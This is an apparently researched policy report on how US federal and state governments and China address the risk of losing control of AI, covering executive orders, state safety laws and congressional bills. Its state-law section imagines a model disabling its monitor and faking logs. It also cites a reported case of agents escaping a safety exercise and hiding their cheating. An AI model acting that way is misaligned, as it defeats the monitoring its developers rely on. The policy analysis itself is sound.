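Until the government wrote standards for red-team tests, the order required companies to report any test results they had on several subjects, including biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to replicate itself. But it did not require them to run these tests, so a company that had not tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it.

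Paul Scharre (2023), an expert on military AI at the Washington think tank CNAS, called all three dangers "somewhat speculative", though the best models already showed early signs of the relevant abilities. He applied that description equally to evasion of control and AI-assisted weapons.

Biden also wanted the US to lead in AI. The title of his October 2024 national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), puts leadership first. The memorandum asked the US AI Safety Institute to run voluntary tests of whether AI models could help with hacking and weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other dangerous models.

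These measures were easy to undo because a president can cancel a predecessor's orders without asking Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made companies report quarterly, but had not finalised it when Trump took office.

### Revocation, and a new mission for the institute

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. Its policy, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, is to maintain and extend American "dominance" in AI, for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. National security could include protection from misuse or even from loss of control, but the policy mentions neither. Vice President Vance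 made much the same argument in Paris a few weeks later.

The US AI Safety Institute survived, although Caleb Withers recalls in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that its survival was uncertain at first. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said its tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also compare American and foreign AI systems, look for hidden flaws in systems from hostile countries, and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome to American companies.

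Most of CAISI's mission concerned misuse or competition. Its focus on "demonstrable" risks also made it harder to justify work on loss of control, which in mid-2025 was still mostly a prediction. The phrase "such as" left some room for other risks, but nothing in the mission was as direct as Peter Kyle's warning about risks from "the models themselves".

Even so, some of CAISI's new work is technically close to research on misalignment. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only under certain conditions. A misaligned model might also behave well until conditions change, even if nobody designed it to. Methods for finding backdoors in Chinese models could therefore help researchers detect misalignment in American ones.

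### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, Trump's main statement on AI, on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed its introduction, which begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". They compare this race to the space race and expect the winner to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

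The plan has three pillars. The innovation pillar covers deregulation, research, worker training and the use of AI in government. The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity. The pillar on diplomacy and security covers exports to allies, controls on exports to rivals, biosecurity and tests of frontier models.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio set out the risks in one sentence of the introduction. They write that the US must stop people from misusing or stealing its technology, and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Loss of control could come under those unforeseen risks, although 28 countries, including the US, had already identified that risk in writing at Bletchley.

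The plan addresses the subject more directly in its section on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output, and robustness is a system's ability to keep working under unusual or hostile conditions. The White House admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict. It recommends a research programme under DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), priority for these subjects in the next national AI research plan, and a hackathon to test AI systems for weaknesses.

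Someone worried about misalignment could ask for the same research, but the stated reason for it is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake". This worry about control is legitimate but narrower than Biden's, because an army can make a system reliable enough for its planned missions without finding out whether it would deceive its operators in an unplanned situation.

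In the part on frontier models, the White House warns of new national security risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and security vulnerabilities. It wants CAISI to test for them with the developers. It leaves out Biden's third example, evasion of human control. It also connects the testing to competition, arguing that the dangers found in American models are likely to preview what adversaries will soon have.

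The biosecurity part concerns companies that make DNA and similar molecules to order. The White House wants every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It also wants these requirements enforced, whereas previously a supplier's own assurance was enough. Suppliers would share data about suspicious customers, making it harder for someone refused by one company to order from another. These measures are meant to stop people, but they would work just as well against an AI system that tried to order a pathogen for its own purposes.

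### Sorting the 103 recommended actions

The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains 103 recommended actions in 30 parts. One way to sort the parts is by the main purpose given in their introductions. A part counts as misuse if it is mainly about hostile people who use AI to do harm or who attack or steal AI systems. It counts as reliability or control if it is mainly about making AI systems predictable and testable, or about coping when they fail. All other parts count as competition, since the White House presents the whole plan as a way to win a race.

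| Concern | Parts | Recommended actions | Share of actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition | 20 | 74 | 72% |
| Misuse, including attacks on AI systems | 7 | 18 | 17% |
| Reliability or control | 3 | 11 | 11% |

The misuse group consists of the parts on protecting AI innovations, deepfakes in court, high-security data centres, critical infrastructure, secure design, frontier models and biosecurity. The reliability group covers interpretability and control, the general science of testing, and incident response.

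Some of these choices are debatable. The part on secure design is mainly about malicious inputs, but its two actions would also make systems more reliable. Counting them under reliability instead would change the totals to 16 for misuse and 13 for reliability. The competition category is also broad, because it includes three actions on free speech and ideological bias and six on helping workers adapt to AI. Without these nine, it would still have 65 actions, or 63% of the plan.

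The count gives a hackathon the same weight as a strategy for the whole electricity grid, so it measures the plan's breadth better than its likely spending. It also counts one action twice, because the White House's recommendation to build national security tests appears in identical words under both frontier models and biosecurity.

Only three of the 11 actions on reliability or control are in the part on interpretability, control and robustness. None of the 103 actions mentions a system that deceives its operators, copies itself or escapes. The White House does want CAISI to measure the "alignment" of Chinese models, meaning how closely they follow Communist Party talking points.

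### How observers read the plan

Early reactions to the plan were largely positive, according to CSET, which thought this might be because the White House had adopted so many suggestions from the public. More than 10,000 people and organisations had responded to its request for ideas, and the recommendations it adopted included continued research on interpretability. CSET noted that the plan left out solar and wind power and, above all, immigration, but did not list loss of control among the omissions.

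Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, welcomed the passages that matter most for safety. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) puts the tests of frontier models first and the discussion of interpretability and control second, but warns that the plan's value will depend on how agencies carry it out. This reading is sensible, since the recommendations are useful for frontier safety even if the White House made them for other reasons.

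Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also liked much of the plan, especially the parts on security. But two of them, Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, argued that its focus on beating China downplayed the danger to both countries of "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control". Their colleague Oscar Delaney thought the plan did too little to make American developers transparent. It did not restore the reports that Biden's order had required, so the government would again depend on what companies chose to share.

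Jenny Marron, also at IAPS, pointed to the three executive orders that Trump signed with the plan. According to CSET, they covered data centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in models that the government buys. The plan's sections on security and control all remained recommendations. The choice of orders is better evidence of the administration's priorities than the number of actions, because Trump could have signed an order on interpretability or biosecurity on the same day.

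Commentators disagree about how central control is to the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of it, while AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists interpretability and model behaviour among its "high-stakes gaps". The first description is too generous, because only three of the plan's 103 actions address these topics. The second seems too harsh, unless the complaint is that the federal government should do much more than fund research.

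The broadest opposition to the US AI Action Plan came from more than 100 civil society groups and academic institutions, which signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* describes the rival plan as an alternative centred on public well-being, shared prosperity, sustainability and security for all. As in the UK, many critics who wanted more attention to AI's harms were not mainly asking for more work on loss of control.

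### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

The most thorough public audit, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), covers progress up to 27 August 2026. It found that, of the 103 recommendations, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54, while nine were in progress and 33 were impossible to verify from public information. Much of the progress was guidance, requests for information, funding announcements and new programmes. There was far less evidence of finished data centres, trained workers or completed export deals.

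Most of the plan's recommendations concerned competition, but even these had produced few final results. For example, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its programme to export American AI but had not publicly chosen any packages. The government had not created the market in computing power that the plan proposed, although it had given more than 600 research teams access to AI resources.

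On misuse, CAISI was testing models and publishing results. The audit lists its assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint assessment with the UK's AISI of Kimi K3's hacking ability. All three models are Chinese, so this work serves competition as well as security. The audit found no public evidence of how other agencies used the results.

Biosecurity had progressed much less. A Biden-era framework from 2024 still asked federally funded researchers to use suppliers that attest to screening orders. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide rules with the enforcement the White House had wanted, and no system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Some of this work may be secret, but a binding rule could hardly be, because suppliers and laboratories would have to know about it to follow it.

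The Wilson Center's article reports funding for places to test AI in agriculture, transport and disaster response, which counts as work on reliability. It doesn't mention the DARPA programme on interpretability and control or the planned hackathon. Both may still have gone ahead, but the public evidence of progress is weakest for the recommendations most closely related to loss of control.

### Testing agreements and the order of June 2026

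In May 2026 CAISI made new agreements with AI developers to test their models. These agreements are voluntary, like those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the institute in August 2024. Given CAISI's mission, they mainly address misuse, though access to a model before release could also help evaluators notice behavior its developer did not intend.

By then, the White House was preparing a broader arrangement. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes reports that Sacks, who was no longer in charge of AI policy at the White House, and other technology leaders had called Trump. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links the delay to fears that the earlier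 version would make the US less competitive.

Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process. It would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
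2. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose trusted partners to receive early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have the model.

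The order mainly addresses misuse, specifically hacking. The threshold depends only on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process. Biden's order included such deception among the abilities that could bring a model within the definition. The new tests, like other tests of hacking ability, are still relevant to loss of control.

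The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, while the Commerce Department is only consulted, through CAISI's parent agency. This arrangement brings in experts on cyberattacks, but the tests are classified, so outside researchers will find it hard to check what the tests cover.

The order also rules out requiring a licence or permission to develop or release a model. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied overseeing AI models at all, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The Congressional Research Service, however, describes the order as expanding voluntary national security oversight, and finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's order. Both descriptions are fair, because the government may examine a model in detail, but only if its developer agrees.

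Trump's order goes further than Biden's in letting agencies test covered models themselves, rather than see only the results of companies' own tests. But developers can decline to take part, whereas Biden's order required companies to report.

The order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This is a poor fit for cases where an agent breaks into a system against its developer's wishes. The main US hacking law generally requires someone to have acted intentionally, which prosecutors would struggle to show if nobody wanted the break-in.

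Although security worries prompted this order, the White House also promised dominance in AI. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called Trump the "most forward leaning President on innovation in American history" and praised him for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies.

### Control of military AI

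Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. Its first aim is speed, and it requires agencies to remove barriers to adoption, obtain the best commercial models "without delay" and buy from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a change from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

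NSPM-11 therefore mainly serves competition, but it also contains some of the Trump White House's clearest language on control. Agencies must make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and prioritise research on all four qualities.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. It defines steerability as the ability to influence a system's internal workings so that the system pursues the goals it is given. This is very close to alignment, though the definition does not use that term. An agency that took the definition seriously would have to ask whether a model had really adopted its objectives or only appeared to follow them during tests.

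It is uncertain whether agencies will ask this. The memorandum gave them 120 days to propose standard test methods, but it doesn't require those methods to cover deception or self-replication. Its definition of AI incident response covers technical malfunctions, attacks and data loss, but doesn't make clear whether an agent pursuing the wrong goal would count as a malfunction. The requirements also apply only to systems the government uses, so they don't prevent a company from developing an uncontrollable model that it doesn't try to sell to the Pentagon.

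Another provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or change it substantially without the government's approval. Otherwise, a supplier could switch off the military's tools in the middle of a war. But the developer may be the first to discover that a model is behaving dangerously, and under such a contract it could not shut the model down on its own, so safety would depend on how quickly the government listened and acted.

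Companies have a strong incentive to agree, because agencies must end contracts with suppliers that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The law firm also expected a possibly radical change to American policy on autonomous weapons, because the memorandum told the Pentagon to update its main directive on them within 90 days.

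The guidance accompanying Biden's memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded both and ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex. Agencies may still have such a ban, but the rescinded guidance no longer guarantees it.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights and privacy. This criticism is mostly about what officials might do with AI. The memorandum's wording on control partly addresses a different worry, about what the AI itself might do.

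### The restriction on Anthropic's models

The White House restricted one company's models in June 2026. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's leaders had described its new system, Mythos/Fable, to the White House in March as an "unstoppable weapon", in the words of people involved in the discussions. Some of Anthropic's partners later reported ways to jailbreak it, or get around its built-in safeguards. The administration responded with a temporary export control that limited access for people who were not US persons, a legal category that generally includes citizens and permanent residents.

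A jailbreak lets a user do something the developer has forbidden, so the administration was responding to misuse. Its choice of an export control suggests it was also concerned about foreign rivals, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. There is no sign that the administration acted out of fear that the model would escape human control.

The restriction still matters for judging how far the White House will go. The White House would not require companies to show their models to the government in the order it issued that same month, yet it was prepared to limit sales of a leading American model when it saw an immediate danger. It had found a legal power it could use quickly against a single company. That power would help little if a model misbehaved inside its developer's data centre in California, since blocking foreign customers would not contain it.

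Whitford and Dress (2026) conclude in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's response to security problems has departed from the plan and created uncertainty in markets. In the plan, competition and security mostly supported each other, since better tests and safer data centres would also help the US to win. The administration restricted Anthropic despite the direct harm to an American company, so the restrictions are stronger evidence of concern about misuse than most of the plan's recommendations.

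### What "Super Intelligence" now means

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal communications with "Super Intelligence", or SI (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to Mills (*Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, 2026), it is Executive Order 14434 and applies to executive agencies' official communications and to documents other than statutes.

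Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far more capable than people, and many who worry about losing control of AI worry most about such systems. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. A federal document that uses the term might be about a chatbot that answers tax questions, so the term alone is not evidence that officials are worried about superhuman AI.

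The order also complicates research on government documents. Anyone who searches them for "superintelligence" to measure concern about loss of control may find a large increase after September 2026 that reflects only a change of vocabulary. Existing laws still use "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, but only Congress could write it into statute.

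Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the renaming an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump had already complained about the word "artificial" when he presented the Action Plan in July 2025. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treats the order as separate from the "morally binding" accord that technology executives signed at the White House the same day.

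Trump has occasionally called AI dangerous. In a television interview in February 2024, before his return to office, he said it was perhaps the most dangerous thing there is, and gave the example of a fake video in which he seemed to endorse a product. That June he told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI was alarming, and mentioned people who say it will take over the human race. At the United Nations in September 2025, he said AI could be one of the greatest things ever but could also be dangerous, and proposed using it to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. In these remarks, the dangers he himself described were forms of misuse, and he attributed the idea of an AI takeover to other people.

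## What have Congress and the US states done about loss of control?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that treats an AI model evading its developer's control as a possible catastrophe. Congress has passed no comparable law, though its members have introduced several bills on the subject since 2025. Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to stop states from making their own rules.

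### How the state laws define a catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), after the veto he convened a working group to design a new approach to frontier models.

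The other two states, New York and Illinois, copied most of California's definitions word for word. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027.

In all three laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

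- give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Only the weapons clause is plainly about misuse. The clause on cyberattacks covers a model that attacks on its own, whether or not somebody told it to, but probably not a hacker who directs a model through every step, because a person is then supervising the model. State lawmakers therefore gave at least as much attention to systems acting without human control as to people using AI as a weapon. The White House, by contrast, left evasion of control out of its plan for testing frontier models.

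California's legislators also listed "loss of control" in their reasons for the law, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. New York's legislators repeated most of that passage but left out the list. The omission makes little practical difference because the two laws' binding definitions are the same.

The laws use the threshold from Biden's revoked order, 10^26 operations, and count any later fine-tuning towards it. A company that trained a very capable model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold would have no duties for that model. California requires its technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

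### What developers must do

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, reduce them and decide whether to release a model. The framework must also cover risks from models they use only internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They send the state a confidential summary of any of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months.

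The duties on models used only inside a company are good evidence that lawmakers were concerned about loss of control, since worry about criminals would hardly explain them. EU law is much less clear about such models.

Companies still choose their own thresholds, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice, but a state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down, a requirement SB 1047 would have imposed. The laws also don't let officials block a release because they consider the model unsafe.

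### When a developer has to report an incident

The laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The last of these applies if even one person is injured, but not if the only harm is property damage. If a model escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, that clause would not apply, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe.

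The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The model must do this outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that an unreleased model switched off its monitoring software during an internal test. Nobody is hurt, so the company has to report the event only if it meets every part of the fourth definition.

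The model must have deceived the company, for example by switching off the monitor and then filling the log with invented entries. Switching off the monitor probably wouldn't count as deception if the model openly wrote in its report that the monitor was slowing down the job.

The exemption for tests also depends on the test's purpose. It doesn't apply if the engineers were testing programming skills, but if they had installed an easily disabled monitor to see what the model would do, the company doesn't have to report the result in any of the three states. This exemption is sensible up to a point, because companies might run fewer such tests if they had to report each bad result to the government. But it also means that the state may not learn about some of the clearest early warnings unless they appear in the confidential summaries.

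The hardest question is whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The company could reasonably say no if the model was mediocre at programming and had no access to anything outside the test, but that answer would be much harder to defend if the model could break into well-defended networks. The company makes this judgement first, and it has an interest in deciding that the risk was small.

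The definitions match, so the answer should be the same in each state, although New York's law applies only if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If the incident is reportable and the engineers knew enough on 1 March to recognise it, the company has until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois and 16 March to tell California.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
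|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
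| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the condition about catastrophic risk matters. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The deception is fairly clear, but the damage was far below $1 billion, so lawyers could dispute whether the attack demonstrated a risk on that scale. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check how a company has interpreted the definition. The state will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

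### Weaker fines and missing audits

California legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal models confidential, according to a legislative bill analysis. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, the Assembly committee noted. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large, while the EU can fine companies 3% of revenue or more.

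All three laws also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but they let the state fine only large developers for failing to report. A well-funded startup with a very large model and few customers could therefore ignore the reporting deadline without risking that fine.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to find out whether companies comply. The criticism is fair, although SB 53 does protect employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a danger or a violation. The final version of New York's RAISE Act has neither audits nor whistleblower protections, as MultiState points out in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

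Illinois went further in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the state's audit requirement the first of its kind. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company and must get access to unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own rules on models that evade oversight, but does not have to judge whether those rules were strict enough.

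Even these laws reflect the wish to lead in AI. California's legislators began their stated reasons for their law by saying that the state leads the world in AI innovation, and they used the same law to plan a public computing cluster. They set no date for building the cluster, and the planning depends on future funding.

### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. If it had become law, California could hardly have enforced SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months later.

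The vote was important for policy on loss of control, but it is weak evidence that senators were worried about that risk. Many opponents of the moratorium wanted to protect children online, musicians' rights or the powers of the states. Supporters argued that dozens of different state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China.

President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a lasting override would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

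California and New York can let a company follow a federal reporting standard instead of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. Illinois would also need the federal standard to require independent audits. A federal law that met these conditions could replace much of the state paperwork without weakening companies' duties, whereas a moratorium would remove those duties without replacing them.

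California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. This exception could matter for military AI, where a loss of control might be especially dangerous.

### What members of Congress have introduced

Congress has proposed much more AI legislation than it has passed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a federal debate that stalled over innovation, competitiveness and how far the government should reach. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Congress had so far done little to rein in the AI industry (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

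The Hawley and Blumenthal bill of September 2025, whose broad definition of loss of control Stix and colleagues cited, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before releasing them. The bill would go beyond both the White House's voluntary tests and the state laws because companies would no longer be the only ones testing for loss of control. It was written by a Republican and a Democrat, which shows some interest in both parties, but its two sponsors are far short of a majority.

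In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. This would pressure companies to accept such a law, but it wouldn't directly make any existing model easier to control. Some people also oppose data centres for other reasons, such as concern about electricity bills.

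By September the worry about control had become more explicit. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were proposing policies amid concern that developers were losing control of their models. The article cites a Semafor report that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. Semafor's sources said a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was a major reason for it. Thune was then Senate majority leader, so his involvement was probably a better sign for the bill than a long list of sponsors from one party would have been. Negotiations are still weaker evidence than a published text, because a bill can lose its strictest parts before anyone introduces it.

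### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that they aimed to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". The announcement also referred to the attack on Hugging Face. No other bill in Congress focused so openly on loss of control.

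Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would ban both permanently, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. That department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

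The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems that aren't yet superintelligent but have any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research. By that description, today's leading models would already be illegal under the bill. Schlangen also points out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement,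 in which AI builds better AI, without defining it.

Schlangen's reading of the traits seems right. The sponsors may not see it as much of an objection, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. They could also reply that it makes little sense to wait for harm when a loss of control might be irreversible. That justifies acting early, but not vague wording in a criminal law. An engineer who faces prison needs to know which systems are forbidden, and a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence gives a prosecutor a lot of discretion. Even the main definition has this problem, because existing models match people at many tasks.

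The bill's supporters include several employees of leading AI companies, according to Cappelletti. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so he would be very unlikely to sign it.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

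How much AI contributed to this is uncertain. In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, Hendrix (2026) thought the campaign had proved that technology policy was no longer a side issue, since candidates had to take positions on AI and data centres. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because voters may care about AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

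Transformer nevertheless wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians can legislate on AI without owing their seats to it, and the new majority will control the committees that decide which bills advance. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A law on loss of control will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

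The prospects for overriding state laws changed more clearly. Rijo (2026) argues in *Democrats win Congress* that the Democrats' victory upended Republican plans to do so. The state laws are therefore safer than they were in 2025, at least from Congress.

Investigations don't need Trump's signature either. Democrats will have subpoena power, Bracy notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. They could use it to demand records of agents that escaped from tests. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advised companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress, think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and check their exposure in states with new attorneys general. In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general is the official who can sue a developer for failing to report an incident.

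New AI laws could still have little to do with loss of control. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the new Congress for AI safety standards but hoped for more attention to consumer protection and access to technology (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). A law about chatbots and children might satisfy many voters without changing how frontier models are tested.

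Casar wants a narrower bill than the September one. In an interview released on 11 November and quoted by Schlangen, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement was an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. A narrow bill would be easier to pass than a new government department, but Congress would have to decide how much of the research an AI system may do before the ban applies. The evaluation organisation METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research.

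## How does China weigh loss of control, and what has it agreed with the US?

Chinese regulators have published increasingly detailed guidance on loss of control every year since 2024, and President Xi Jinping has said that AI should "always remain under human control". China's binding AI rules, however, mostly cover content. China and the United States have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but that commitment alone would not stop a misaligned model.

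### Three versions of a safety framework

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers vaguely to issues of control. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published ten months later by the Chinese standards committee TC260, is much plainer. It describes a risk that AI will acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". TC260 drafts many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

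This was the last of 26 risks in the framework. TC260 put it under ethics, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The only technical countermeasure it listed for this risk was emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors. Such controls might stop a faulty system in a power station but wouldn't reveal whether a model was deceiving its operators.

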